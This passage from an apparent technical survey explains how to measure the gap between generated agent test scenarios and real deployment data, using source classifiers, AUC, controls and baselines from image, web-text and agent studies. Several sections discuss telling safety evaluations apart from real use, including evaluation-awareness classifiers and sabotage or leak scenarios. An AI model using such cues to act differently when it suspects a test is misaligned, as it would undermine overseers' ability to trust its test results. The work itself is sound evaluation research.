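The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, also affects the transcript. In Badertdinov and Golubev's data, Claude Opus 4.7 made 37 percent of its edits with a built-in editing tool in a generic harness and 92 percent in Claude Code. Reasoning effort can matter too, since GPT-5.5 averaged 24 actions per task at the medium setting and 43 at the highest. A developer who compares test runs of a new model with logs of last year's product could therefore get an AUC near 1 even if the scenarios were identical.

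The best remedy is to run the same model, in the same harness and at the same settings, on both pools. For scenarios taken from deployment, this means rebuilding the user's environment, and the rebuilt version may lose whatever made the original unusual. An easier option is to delete the agent's messages and tool calls and keep the user's messages and the tool results. This only partly works, because the results still depend on which tool calls the agent made.

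### Features

The comparison should start with simple counts of words, turns, bullet points and tool calls, because these often account for most of a classifier's ability to tell generated tasks from real ones. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared 1,851 questions generated with a Google tool from a university faculty's documents with 322 questions from students. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. Kucia and Gawlik report a Cliff's delta of 0.917, which is the chance that a random generated question is longer than a random student's, minus the chance that it is shorter. Cliff's delta equals 2 × AUC − 1, so word count alone has an AUC of about 0.96. A neural network with an AUC of 0.98 on the same questions would be only slightly better than word count.

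These were questions for a chatbot, but generated agent scenarios seem to show a similar pattern. When graduate students rated the realism of the transcripts in *ATBench*, they gave the user's messages lower marks than the tool definitions. Li and colleagues suspect the reason is that generated users put all the background and constraints into one message. The overall rating was still 4.09 out of 5. A rater who sees one transcript at a time can find each one plausible without noticing that the users all write the same way.

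Word frequencies capture more and are still easy to interpret, because the tester can list the words that most affected the prediction. *ft_drift*, the tool in Husain's demonstration, fits a random forest to word frequencies. It detects changes in templates and data formats but not changes in meaning. Word counts also don't capture order, so "ask before sending" and "send before asking" differ only in their verb endings.

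Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They detect differences in topic well but can miss differences in behavior. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave 24 user simulators the goals of real users and compared the resulting conversations with the originals. When they embedded the raw conversations and grouped them into clusters, every simulator looked close to the real users because the topics were the same. They then had a language model describe each user's behavior, such as how the user split up a request or reacted to a mistake, and embedded the descriptions instead. The gaps became much larger, and a logistic regression separated real from simulated users with 91 to 99.6 percent accuracy. A classifier trained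 on the raw embeddings might also have found more differences than the clustering did.

A fine-tuned encoder is a small language model that the tester trains further on the labelled pools. It can use word order and combinations of features, such as the combination of tone and deadlines that the logistic regression could not detect in the earlier example. However, it easily memorises small datasets, and many encoders cut off long inputs, so they may not process the end of a long transcript. With enough data, an encoder probably gives the best estimate of how separable two pools are, but it reveals little about what makes them differ.

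A prompted language model needs no training labels, but it relies on assumptions about what generated text looks like, which may be wrong. In *TRACER* (2026), a judge compared real records of customer-service agents with synthetic ones and picked the synthetic one as human-written in 57.0 percent of retail pairs and 68.9 percent of telecom pairs. By the earlier conversion, those are AUCs of 0.43 and 0.31. The telecom figure suggests that the judge found a consistent difference but mistook it for a sign of human writing, so it doesn't show that the synthetic records are better than parity. A trained classifier could have learned the opposite rule and scored 0.69.

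Testers can instruct a prompted judge to focus on particular features. *Fence* (2026) instructs its judge to consider only language patterns, coherence and similar qualities, and to ignore most conflicts with the background information because real data contain errors too. However, testers can't easily confirm that the judge followed the instructions. With a trained classifier, they can delete a feature from the input, which guarantees that the classifier doesn't use it.

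### Controls

Most testers split their data into folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. Random folds are a mistake when scenarios come in families, like those Jia and colleagues generated from each set of examples, because closely related scenarios end up in both the training and test data. The classifier could then label a scenario correctly by recognising the name of a permit office, without having learned anything general about the generator.

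The solution is to keep all variants of a seed or template in the same fold. Tasks derived from deployment also need to be grouped by user or organisation, because one person's tasks share project names and a way of signing off. Badertdinov and Golubev's split, in which no repository appeared in both halves, is a good model. Grouping also gives a more accurate sample size for the significance test, which assumes independent items.

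Matching removes a known difference between the two pools. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined what a classifier learns when it separates benchmark questions from chat requests using a language model's internal activations. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, and the chat requests 113. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length, then matched each bin with the same number of chat requests of similar length, which left 1,076 items in each pool.

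The same procedure works for topic, tools and risk category, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five length bands, eight topics, six sets of tools and four risk categories make 960 cells, or about two tasks per cell in a pool of 2,000. Testers usually have to use broad categories and accept that matching will discard a lot of data.

Formatting traces include Markdown symbols, the order of fields in a file, invented company names and the style of ID numbers. Deployment-derived tasks also have traces, such as placeholders where a pipeline removed a name. The pipeline may also have used a language model to rewrite the requests as standalone instructions. Both pools would then contain machine-written prose, which may lower the AUC even if the generated tasks differ from real ones in other ways.

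In Devbunova's main experiment, a classifier trained to distinguish benchmark questions from chat requests mostly learned to recognise exam formatting. It was almost perfect on those two kinds of prompt. Devbunova then had a language model rewrite chat requests as multiple-choice questions and similar exercises, and the classifier labelled 94.5 percent of them "evaluation". It gave that label to none of a set of conversational test items.

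Some of the rewrites contained a filled-in "Answer:" field by accident. Before Devbunova removed these fields, the classifier labelled only 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation", because the fields partly hid another trace. A tester should therefore expect some controls to raise the AUC.

When Devbunova trained the classifier on all four combinations of format and purpose, the error on reformatted chat requests fell to 7.2 percent. This is the right design, but the result is less conclusive than it looks because the test items came from the same four datasets as the training items. The classifier may have learned to recognise the datasets rather than the purpose of a prompt.

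Controls can also remove differences that matter. Students in Kucia and Gawlik's survey wrote requests like "Timetable?", and an agent that receives one has to guess or ask. If a tester matches on length, the shortest real requests drop out, along with any mistakes they would have caused. It is therefore better to report the AUC before and after each control than only the final figure.

### A baseline from two naturalistic pools

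Real data from two sources also differ, as the earlier examples from Uber and self-driving cars showed. So an AUC of 0.75 between generated and real tasks is hard to interpret without knowing what the same classifier scores on real tasks from two different offices, authors or months.

Mehri and colleagues built such a baseline by pairing each real conversation with one in which a different real user had a similar goal. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. For GPT-5.4, one of the best simulators, the divergence from real users was 0.248 for coding and 0.479 for writing, which is too large for ordinary variation between users to explain. However, both groups of real users came from one public collection of chats, so the baseline probably understates how much users differ between, say, a law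 firm and a software company.

An even stricter check splits a single pool at random and compares the halves. The true AUC is then 0.5, so a higher score suggests chance or a procedural mistake, such as related items on both sides of a split. Badertdinov and Golubev split repeated runs of the same agent in half and found that the halves differed on at least three of six measures of behaviour in 0.8 percent of splits. Different agents with similar success rates differed that much in 96.7 percent of pairs. Kucia and Gawlik drew random samples of 165 from their generated questions and found that the mix of topics differed from that of the full set by an average of 0.016 bits. The gap between generated and student questions was 0.203 bits, so the small number of student questions did not explain it.

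The random split checks the procedure, while the comparison of two naturalistic pools shows how much real data can differ from other real data. This second comparison is only useful if it uses the same classifier, the same controls and about the same number of items as the main comparison. If an agent will serve many companies, the two pools should come from different companies, because a good agent has to cope with that much variation anyway.

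### When harm and origin go together

Attempted leaks, sabotage and fraud are far more common in safety tests than in real logs. Ahlqvist and colleagues note that high-stakes situations like those in their coding audits are uncommon in deployment. A source classifier can therefore do well by detecting harm. If half of the generated tasks and 2 percent of the real ones tempt the agent to leak something, a classifier that detects only such temptations has an AUC of 1/2 + (0.50 − 0.02)/2 = 0.74.

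That score doesn't show that the generated leaks are unrealistic. Souly and colleagues found that their sabotage scenarios remained distinguishable from real use, although ordinary tasks in the same environment were not reliably distinguishable. They argue that this may be unavoidable, since models are probably not yet deployed in such high-stakes situations. They also argue that the difference would do little damage if the same situations came up in deployment, because the model would be just as suspicious there.

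To separate harm from origin, a tester needs a design like Devbunova's, with four groups of tasks: harmful generated, harmful real, harmless generated and harmless real. Harmful real tasks are scarce. Incident reports can supply some, and attacks that people wrote during security exercises are a possible substitute, but a few dozen tasks are too few to detect small differences. With 40 harmful generated tasks and 40 harmful real ones, the AUC has to be above about 0.61 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

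An approach that takes less work is to ask the generator for a harmless version of every harmful scenario, with the same office, characters and tools but a harmless request. Comparing these versions with ordinary real tasks measures the traces the generator leaves, separately from the harmful content. The comparison can't show whether the harmful parts are realistic. Applying the resulting classifier to the harmful scenarios wouldn't show this either, because classifiers can behave unpredictably on kinds of items that were missing from their training data. For example, neither version of Devbunova's classifier labelled any of 920 harmful prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as "evaluation".

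Ignoring this problem can also make a test worse, because the easiest way to make a safety test look like ordinary use is to take out the danger. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the model under test criticise each simulated message until it looked more like deployment. The realism win rate rose for all four models, but the simulated users became less openly harmful and applied less pressure, and the audits matched their intended purpose less closely. For GPT-5.5, the score for matching that purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Anyone who uses a source classifier to improve a generator should check that the scenarios still contain the temptation they are meant to test.

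### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has 2,000 generated tasks for an email agent, made from 100 seeds, and 2,000 tasks derived from deployment in one office. Half of the generated tasks and 2 percent of the real ones involve a possible leak. The developer also has 2,000 tasks from a second office for the baseline. The developer gives a fine-tuned encoder only the instructions and adds one control at a time.

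| Control added | Tasks per pool | AUC, generated against first office | AUC, first office against second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random folds) | 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Folds grouped by seed and by user | 2,000 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Formatting traces removed | 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Possible leaks set aside | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Topic and tools matched | 700 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Length matched | 450 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

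The 0.99 in the top row looks like stronger evidence that the generated tasks differ from real ones than it is, because even the two offices score 0.78 with random folds. That baseline is high largely because tasks from the same user appear on both sides of each split, and grouping the folds by user lowers it by 0.10.

In the last row, the AUC is 0.74 for the generated tasks and 0.61 for the baseline. If all the tasks were independent, each figure would have a standard error of about 0.02. The true uncertainty is greater because the tasks come from a limited number of seeds and users, but the gap of 0.13 is probably real. An AUC of 0.74 means the TV between the matched pools is at least 0.28, using the earlier conversion.

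Some of the decline comes from having less training data rather than from the controls. The encoder has 2,000 tasks per pool at the start and 450 in the last row. To check how much this matters, the developer repeats the third row with a random 450 tasks per pool. The AUC is 0.92 instead of 0.94, so the smaller sample explains only a little of the drop to 0.74.

Long instructions tend to have more bullet points, so whichever control comes first also removes the effect that length and formatting share. The drops in AUC, 0.10 for length and 0.03 for formatting, therefore don't measure their separate effects. The last two rows also cover different requests. The 0.84 applies to requests at their usual lengths, while the 0.74 compares unusually long real requests with unusually short generated ones.

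The developer then reads the tasks that the encoder still classifies most confidently. The generated ones give the recipient's full name and job title, while real users write "send it to Sam". This could well matter for leaks, because an agent that has to work out which Sam the user means can pick the wrong one. If the remaining difference had been that generated tasks use the word "ensure" more often, the same AUC of 0.74 would have been much less worrying. To find out whether the names matter, the developer would have to change them in some tasks and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

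### Reading three comparisons together

A developer who trains an agent on some scenarios and tests it on others has training, test and deployment pools to compare. The pairs Husain suggests checking include training against evaluation data and training against production data. Test against deployment is the third pair, and the three AUCs together are more informative than any one of them. The figures below are also invented.

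| Training against test | Training against deployment | Test against deployment | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.93 | Training and test share a generator or template, so the test says little about transfer |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 | The test resembles deployment and the training data don't, so a good score is evidence of transfer |
| 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.93 | The test is the odd one out, so even a bad score may not carry over |
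| 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | All three differ, so a good score shows that the agent coped with one shift, but perhaps not the one it will meet |
| 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 | The classifier found no difference, perhaps because it was too weak |

The top row shows the shared-generator problem. The agent's test score may still be right, but the test provides little evidence either way. Shared seeds, a shared simulator or the same clean-up script would also produce this row.

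A developer can also check the three numbers against one another. Among the training, test and deployment pools, the TV between any two can't exceed the sum of the other two TVs. Suppose the AUCs are 0.52, 0.93 and 0.65. An AUC of 0.93 requires a TV of at least 0.63. If the other two classifiers were the best possible, their TVs would be at most 0.04 and 0.30, a sum of only 0.34. So, sampling error aside, either at least one of those two classifiers missed some of the difference between its pools, or the developer prepared the pools differently for different comparisons.

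The fourth row can mislead when different language models wrote the training and test scenarios. A classifier may easily tell the two sets apart, which makes the test seem independent, even though both sets share habits that real users lack. Mehri and colleagues found that 30 percent of the pairs among their 24 simulators had a divergence below 0.10, but no simulator had a divergence below 0.246 from real users. Pairs from the same model family tended to be the most alike, but switching to another developer's model does not guarantee a different style.

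To find out, the developer can train a classifier to distinguish training scenarios from deployment data, then apply it to the test scenarios. If it labels most of them "generated", they probably share the features that set the training scenarios apart from real use, and the test is less independent of training than one might infer from an AUC of 0.93 between the two. If it labels most of them "deployment", the test scenarios may be closer to real use on those features, or they may differ from real use in a way the classifier never learned to detect. The AUC for test against deployment helps distinguish these last two cases.

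## Controlled experiments with known sources and planted shifts

In some experiments, researchers know which source every item came from, or have deliberately altered one of two matching pools, so they can check what a source classifier detects and what it misses. Classifiers usually separate the pools well in these experiments, even when people can barely tell them apart. An accuracy of 90 percent is therefore not by itself a sign that something is wrong with a generated pool.

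### Image collections

In the best-known experiment of this kind, a game called "Name That Dataset", Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which of the image collections then used in computer vision research an image came from. The classifier was highly accurate. They also found that models often did badly on collections they had not been trained on. A model that recognised cars well in one collection might fail on cars in another, so at least some of the differences between collections affected performance.

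Over the next decade, researchers built much larger and more varied collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of them: YFCC (100 million photos from Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages). They trained a neural network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It classified 84.7 percent of the test images correctly, while guessing would get 33.3 percent. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 percent.

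Twenty machine learning researchers tried the same task. They could browse labelled images for as long as they liked, and each then classified 100 new ones. Their average accuracy was 45.4 percent, and only two got more than half right. They mentioned some cues that probably helped a little, such as white backgrounds in DataComp, and others that occur in all three collections, such as the presence of people.

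Liu and He tested two uninteresting explanations for the network's success. It might have detected traces of image compression, so they blurred the images, added noise or shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and retrained the network. Accuracy fell, but never below 68.4 percent. It might also have memorised its training images, so they drew three fake collections at random from YFCC. The network could memorise which collection each training image came from, but it did no better than chance on new images. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) later traced the differences between the real collections to both the structure and the content of the images.

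The way the images were gathered seems to matter a lot. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six. Accuracy was below 80 percent only for the four combinations that include both DataComp and LAION, which both come from Common Crawl. In this case, the collections that were harder to separate were also closer to interchangeable as training data. On LAION images, a model trained on DataComp had a loss (a measure of error) of 1.80, compared with 1.78 for a model trained on LAION and 2.76 for one trained on YFCC.

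### Web text and the models trained on it

In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) ran the experiment on seven text collections used to train language models. All seven come from Common Crawl, and they differ mainly in how their makers extracted the text and filtered out junk, duplicates and low-quality pages. Mansour and Heckel trained a small language model on 160 million tokens (words or parts of words) from each collection to identify which collection a passage came from, then tested it on 8,192 new passages from each.

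The classifier identified which of three similarly filtered collections (C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb) a passage came from 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. With two collections, its accuracy ranged from 69.4 percent (C4 and DolmaCC) to 99.2 percent (FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline). Two machine learning researchers studied examples from C4 and FineWeb and then tried to sort 100 passages. They averaged 63 percent, compared with about 87 percent for the classifier.

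Some of the cues were simple. The software that extracted the text for DCLM-Baseline often puts blank lines between sentences, which makes the collection very easy to recognise. For C4 and FineWeb, Mansour and Heckel removed one kind of information at a time and trained the classifier again:

| Version of the C4 and FineWeb passages | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o mini, keeping the format | 83.2 |
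| Line breaks, lists and similar formatting removed | 72.4 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o mini, with formatting discouraged | 66.0 |
| Word frequencies only | 63.5 |

Formatting accounts for a large part of the difference, but no single feature accounts for all of it. Rewriting did little to reduce the difference when the format stayed the same. A developer who has a language model rewrite both generated and real tasks to make their style uniform may therefore remove less of the difference than expected.

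Mansour and Heckel also measured how well a model trained on one collection predicts text from another, using perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. A classifier separated DCLM-Baseline from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text, with 98.5 percent accuracy. On FineWeb-Edu, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline had a perplexity 22 percent higher than a model trained on FineWeb-Edu itself. In the opposite direction, the increase was 77 percent, though unexpected blank lines may account for part of it. A source classifier's accuracy stays the same if its two labels are swapped, so it can't show that transfer is much harder in one direction than in the other.

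Low separability can be misleading too. Mansour and Heckel point out that a classifier will often misclassify examples from two collections that mix the same sources in different proportions. If 60 percent of one office's tasks are about scheduling and 40 percent are about payments, and another office has the reverse, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.20, so even the best classifier would be right only 60 percent of the time. An agent that makes all its serious mistakes on payments would make 50 percent more of them in the second office.

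A classifier can also identify which collection a model was trained on from text the model generates. Mansour and Heckel took three public models, each trained on a different collection, and had each generate 8,192 passages starting from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original collections identified the right one for 89.2 percent of the generated passages, almost the same as its 89.8 percent on original text. The source was harder to identify after models were trained to follow instructions. In a comparison of two collections, accuracy fell from 97.4 percent on text from the original models to 89.1 percent on text from their instruction-following versions.

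However, a classifier trained for a different comparison told the model-written passages from the originals with about 90 percent accuracy in each of the three collections. So the passages closely resembled their source in the features that distinguish one collection from another, but not in the features that distinguish people's writing from a model's. Similarly, a classifier trained to tell one office's tasks from another's might assign generated tasks to the right office nearly every time, even if the tasks were unrealistic.

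### Identifying the generator

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an encoder as a provenance classifier to identify which of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3) had written a response. They collected 11,000 responses from each model to the same prompts, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The classifier was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Since every model answered the same prompts, differences in the prompts can't explain this accuracy.

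Closely related models were harder to distinguish. The classifier identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 wrote a response with 59.8 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When one model wrote all the responses and only the sampling method (how it chooses each next word) varied, the classifier distinguished pairs of methods with at most 60 percent accuracy. The traces therefore seem to come from how developers train a model, and changing its sampling settings is unlikely to hide them.

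Sun and colleagues altered the responses in several ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

| Version of the responses | Accuracy, five chat models (percent) |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4 |
| Words in random order, no punctuation | 88.9 |
| Formatting only, with the text masked | 73.1 |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1 |
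| Letters in random order | 39.1 |

Word choice is a strong cue, since shuffling the words lowered accuracy by only about eight percentage points. GPT-4o often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". A classifier given only the first token of a response was about 50 percent accurate.

Word choice can't be the only cue, because classifiers can still identify the generator after translation into Chinese, which replaces every English word. Sun and colleagues had a language model describe the differences in content, and it described GPT-4o as giving more detail and background, and Claude as keeping to the essential points. If one generator of agent scenarios always explains who the recipient is and why the file is sensitive, the agent has more information than it would get from a terse request. Some of what identifies a generator may therefore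 affect the agent's behaviour, and paraphrasing the scenarios would probably not remove it.

These traces pass from one model to another through training data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen model, one on responses from Llama and the other on responses from Gemma, and a classifier told the copies apart with 98.9 percent accuracy. When they fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent. So a developer who uses one model to write training scenarios and another to write test scenarios may still have a shared-generator problem if both models learned from the output of a third.

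Mansour and Heckel's small classifier could not tell GPT-4o's answers from DeepSeek-V3's on prompts from OpenHermes, a public collection of instructions (51.3 percent accuracy). A much stronger encoder, of the type that Sun and colleagues used, reached 70 percent. Mansour and Heckel suspect that DeepSeek-V3 had trained on GPT-4o's answers to the same prompts. To show that this explanation is plausible, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers. Accuracy at distinguishing the Qwen model from GPT-4o fell from 97.4 to 79.8 percent.

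Yet Sun and colleagues separated GPT-4o from DeepSeek-V3 with 97.2 percent accuracy on prompts from a different collection. How separable two generators are therefore depends on what they are asked to write, and none of these experiments asked for agent scenarios. To find out whether two generators would give independent training and test sets, a developer would have to compare them on the actual scenario-writing prompts.

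### Detecting synthetic data in finished products

Generator traces can be detectable even without access to the generated text. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built text classifiers, summarisers and statistical plots, half of them from real data only and half from partly or wholly synthetic data. They then tried to identify which were which. Because of the even split, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

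A classifier trained on synthetic text tends to be more confident about synthetic texts. To audit a text classifier, such as one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, researchers sent it 200 synthetic texts and recorded its average confidence in the correct labels. They set the cut-off for judging that a classifier had been trained with synthetic data by training 20 classifiers, half on real data and half with synthetic data. The audit was 86.8 percent accurate on average. For summarisers, they measured how closely the output matched summaries written by people, and the best version of the test was 88.0 percent accurate.

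Wu and colleagues used scatter plots that place similar texts near each other, and trained an image classifier to recognise the plots that included synthetic texts. The paper's 96.6 percent accuracy is for classifying these plots of whole datasets, so it should not be quoted as an accuracy for detecting synthetic text.

The plots were recognisable because synthetic texts from different categories were further apart than real ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to giving the language model a label, such as "positive", for which it produced an especially typical example. Agent scenarios could have the same problem. A scenario that a model writes to illustrate "data leak" may be a more obvious leak than most real ones in an office, and a safety judge trained on such scenarios might be too confident about borderline cases. This is speculation, since Wu and colleagues did not study agents.

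The trace left by synthetic data also did little apparent harm in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Classifiers trained on synthetic data were about as accurate on real test texts as those trained on real data, even though the audit could usually identify which ones these were. But they had adjusted their generation prompts to achieve this accuracy, so the result doesn't show how often generated data are equally harmless in practice.

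### Planted shifts in images

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the sources but had not created the differences between them. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) created the differences, then tested several methods of detecting them. They started with two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. They altered the test sets by adding noise, rotating and zooming pictures, making changes designed to fool a neural network, or removing some images from one category. Most of these changes affected 10, 50 or 100 percent of the images.

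One of the methods was the classifier two-sample test described earlier. Rabanser and colleagues call its source classifier a "domain classifier" and trained it on half of the original and altered images. The method that did best overall runs both sets of images through a network already trained to recognise the digits or objects, then tests whether the network's outputs are distributed differently for the two sets. It uses no source labels for training. A simple baseline compared the raw pixels. The table gives the percentage of planted shifts that each method detected.

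| Test images available | Domain classifier | Outputs of the recognition network | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| 100 | 21 | 47 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 70 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 79 | 72 |

With 100 test images, the domain classifier missed about four out of five planted shifts, and many collections of agent scenarios are not much larger than that. It probably did badly on small samples partly because it used half of the images for training. Text classifiers may do better on small samples, because their encoders have learned a great deal about language before a tester trains them. Sun and colleagues' encoder identified the generator well above chance after training on as few as 10 samples.

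Some types of shift were much harder to detect than others. Rabanser and colleagues found that, with 1,000 test images, the method using the recognition network's outputs detected 97 percent of the large rotations and similar changes, 40 percent of the cases with images missing from one category, and 10 percent of the cases with faint noise. The cases with missing images resemble the example of the two offices, because every remaining image is genuine and only the proportions have changed.

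Rabanser and colleagues also found two shifts that were easy to detect but harmless. The first was in photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. They trained a network to recognise the objects from angles of 0 to 175 degrees and tested it on angles of 180 to 355 degrees. The detection methods found a clear difference, but the network recognised the objects just as well from the new angles. The second was in the handwritten digits, whose standard division into training and test images is supposed to be random. The images that the domain classifier assigned most confidently to the test set included many sixes, and on closer inspection the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. This difference was highly statistically significant (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) but did not affect digit recognition.

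One proposed way to distinguish harmful from harmless shifts is to hand-label the new items that the domain classifier is most confident about, then check how well the original model does on them. If the model does badly, the shift is probably harmful. In the experiments, this required labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the whole sample.

The equivalent check for an agent would be to run it on the real tasks that look least like the generated ones and compare its failure rate with the test result. This would be much more direct than the AUC, but if failures are rare, it would need more tasks than the image experiments did. An agent that leaks a file in 2 percent of tasks would leak only one, on average, in a sample of 50. The check would also miss any failures caused by features that the source classifier did not use.

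### Planted faults in agent data

The closest equivalents for agents are the experiments in which Wang and colleagues tested *SynAE*. They used three benchmarks: 225 conversations about tourist attractions (T1), 200 tool-using tasks such as file operations and travel booking (BFCL), and 260 yes-or-no questions about planning (ACP). They treated the originals as real data, then damaged copies of them in known ways. The experiments can show whether a measure detects a particular kind of damage, but not how far generated tasks usually are from real use, because the originals are public benchmarks, not records of deployment.

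Three of the faults were easy to control:

- Masking hides between 10 and 90 percent of the words in the instructions, and a language model fills the gaps.
- Oversampling repeats one item until it makes up between 10 and 90 percent of the dataset.
- Invalidation leaves the instructions alone but replaces some tool inputs or final answers with ones that don't accomplish the task.

*SynAE* compares the original dataset with its synthetic copy one aspect at a time, without a source classifier. For instructions, it compares attributes such as length, city and type of attraction, and checks whether each reply is as closely related to the instruction before it as in the original. For tool calls, it compares the mix of tools, the number of calls, and which tool tends to follow which. For final answers, it uses embeddings to calculate precision, the share of synthetic answers that are close to some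 real answer, and recall, the share of real answers that are close to some synthetic one. Finally, it runs three agents on both datasets and compares their success rates and ranking.

Those are all measures of fidelity, or similarity to the original. *SynAE* also measures variety, and it measures validity by having a language model judge whether the tool calls and answers accomplish the task. Each fault affected some of these measures and left others almost unchanged:

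| Fault | Clear effect | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent of words masked (T1) | The distance between attributes rose from 0 to 0.56 | The ranking of the three agents stayed the same |
| One item repeated to fill 90 percent (T1) | Recall of final answers was 0.49, against 0.92 without the repeats | Precision was still 0.88 |
| One item repeated to fill 90 percent (ACP) | The average gap in agents' success rates was 0.40, against 0.04 without the repeats | Recall was still 0.96 |
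| Invalidation (T1) | Validity fell in proportion to the number of damaged items | The instructions were unchanged, so measures of them could not respond |

The third row shows that a measure can work well on one dataset and fail on another. Recall detected the repeated item in T1, where final answers are descriptions of attractions. It failed in ACP, where every answer is "yes" or "no", so a dataset that consists almost entirely of one question can still have nearly all the right answers.

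Wang and colleagues conclude that no single measure is sufficient, mainly because the measures can move in opposite directions. Masking made the T1 instructions less like the originals but more varied, while oversampling made them less similar as a set and less varied. Simple measures could also be misleading. When Wang and colleagues generated new T1 conversations, the vocabulary became steadily closer to the original as they increased the number of examples from zero to five. But when they used the same examples each time, the distance between attributes rose from 0.65 with one example to 0.88 with five.

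A rough calculation shows how an ideal source classifier would respond to the same faults. If one of the 225 T1 conversations fills 90 percent of the copy, TV is about 0.90, because that conversation makes up less than half a percent of the original. The best possible accuracy is then about 95 percent, even though every conversation in the copy is genuine. With invalidation, a classifier that reads only the instructions would stay at 50 percent however many answers were wrong. To do better, it would also have to read the answers and recognise that they don't fit the instructions.

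The result most relevant to transfer comes from data that Wang and colleagues generated with NVIDIA NeMo, an industry tool, rather than damaged by hand. They had the same model write two versions of T1, one at a low temperature (a setting that controls randomness) and one at a higher temperature. One of the three agents succeeded on 96 percent of the original tasks, 64 percent of the low-temperature ones and 30 percent of the high-temperature ones.

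By most measures of similarity, however, the high-temperature version was slightly closer to the original. Its distance from the original was 0.81 for the mix of cities, compared with 0.90 for the low-temperature version, and 0.48 for the order of tool calls, compared with 0.55. A developer who chose the closer version would have picked the one that underestimated the agent's success rate by 66 percentage points instead of 32. A small language model judged whether the agents had succeeded, so some of the gap may come from its errors.

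## Comparisons with records of real use

Only logs of deployed products can show how far test material is from real use, and few developers publish comparisons with them. The published comparisons cover software developers at one company, users of a public chatbot, people who want mental health support, and customers of a Brazilian bank. All found clear differences, but their methods detect different things and sometimes give different results for which material is closest to real use.

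### The mix of tasks

Lv and colleagues compared several agent benchmarks with the 76,155 OpenClaw sessions from which they built *RealClawBench*. They sorted every session and benchmark task into the same set of categories, and calculated the total variation distance (TV) between the sessions' mix of categories and each benchmark's. They repeated the comparison with 11,638 sessions from a later period, none of which had supplied a task for *RealClawBench*.

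| Benchmark | TV from original sessions | TV from later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 0.271 | 0.263 |
| WildClawBench | 0.370 | 0.427 |
| Claw-Eval | 0.538 | 0.621 |
| WorkArena | 0.798 | 0.871 |
| SWE-bench | 0.804 | 0.823 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.971 | 0.978 |
| WebArena | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OSWorld | 1.000 | 1.000 |

By the earlier formula, the best classifier that knew only a task's category would be right 64 percent of the time for RealClawBench and 90 percent for SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from software projects. A category leaves out almost everything about a task, so the TVs between categories are minimums for the TVs between full tasks. RealClawBench is about as close to the later sessions as to its own source, so its mix of categories is not specific to the period it came from.

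A distance of 1.000 means that the benchmark and the sessions have no category in common. Lv and colleagues designed their categories for the work developers do in OpenClaw, whereas WebArena consists of website tasks and OSWorld of desktop tasks. They point out that the figure doesn't mean those tasks are unrealistic. At a company whose staff mostly use agents to fill in web forms, WebArena might well be the closest benchmark and RealClawBench one of the furthest.

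The paper reports two very different Jensen–Shannon divergences between RealClawBench and its own source sessions. The figure is 0.146 in the comparison with other benchmarks and 0.029 in a separate check of whether filtering had distorted the mix of task types. Appendix H describes how Lv and colleagues calculated the larger figure, but doesn't explain why the two differ.

The most likely explanation for the gap between the two figures is that the first comparison used finer categories, since merging categories hides any differences within them. Lv and colleagues also guaranteed rare categories a minimum number of tasks, and the effect of this would be clearer in a finer breakdown. The two comparisons can't have used the same categories, because a divergence of 0.029 bits is only possible if TV is at most about 0.20, and the first comparison has a TV of 0.271. Units don't explain the gap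 either, since both figures are in bits, a scale on which pools with nothing in common score 1. The abstract quotes only figures from the filtering check, which make the benchmark look closer to real use than the comparison with other benchmarks does.

### The wording of the instructions

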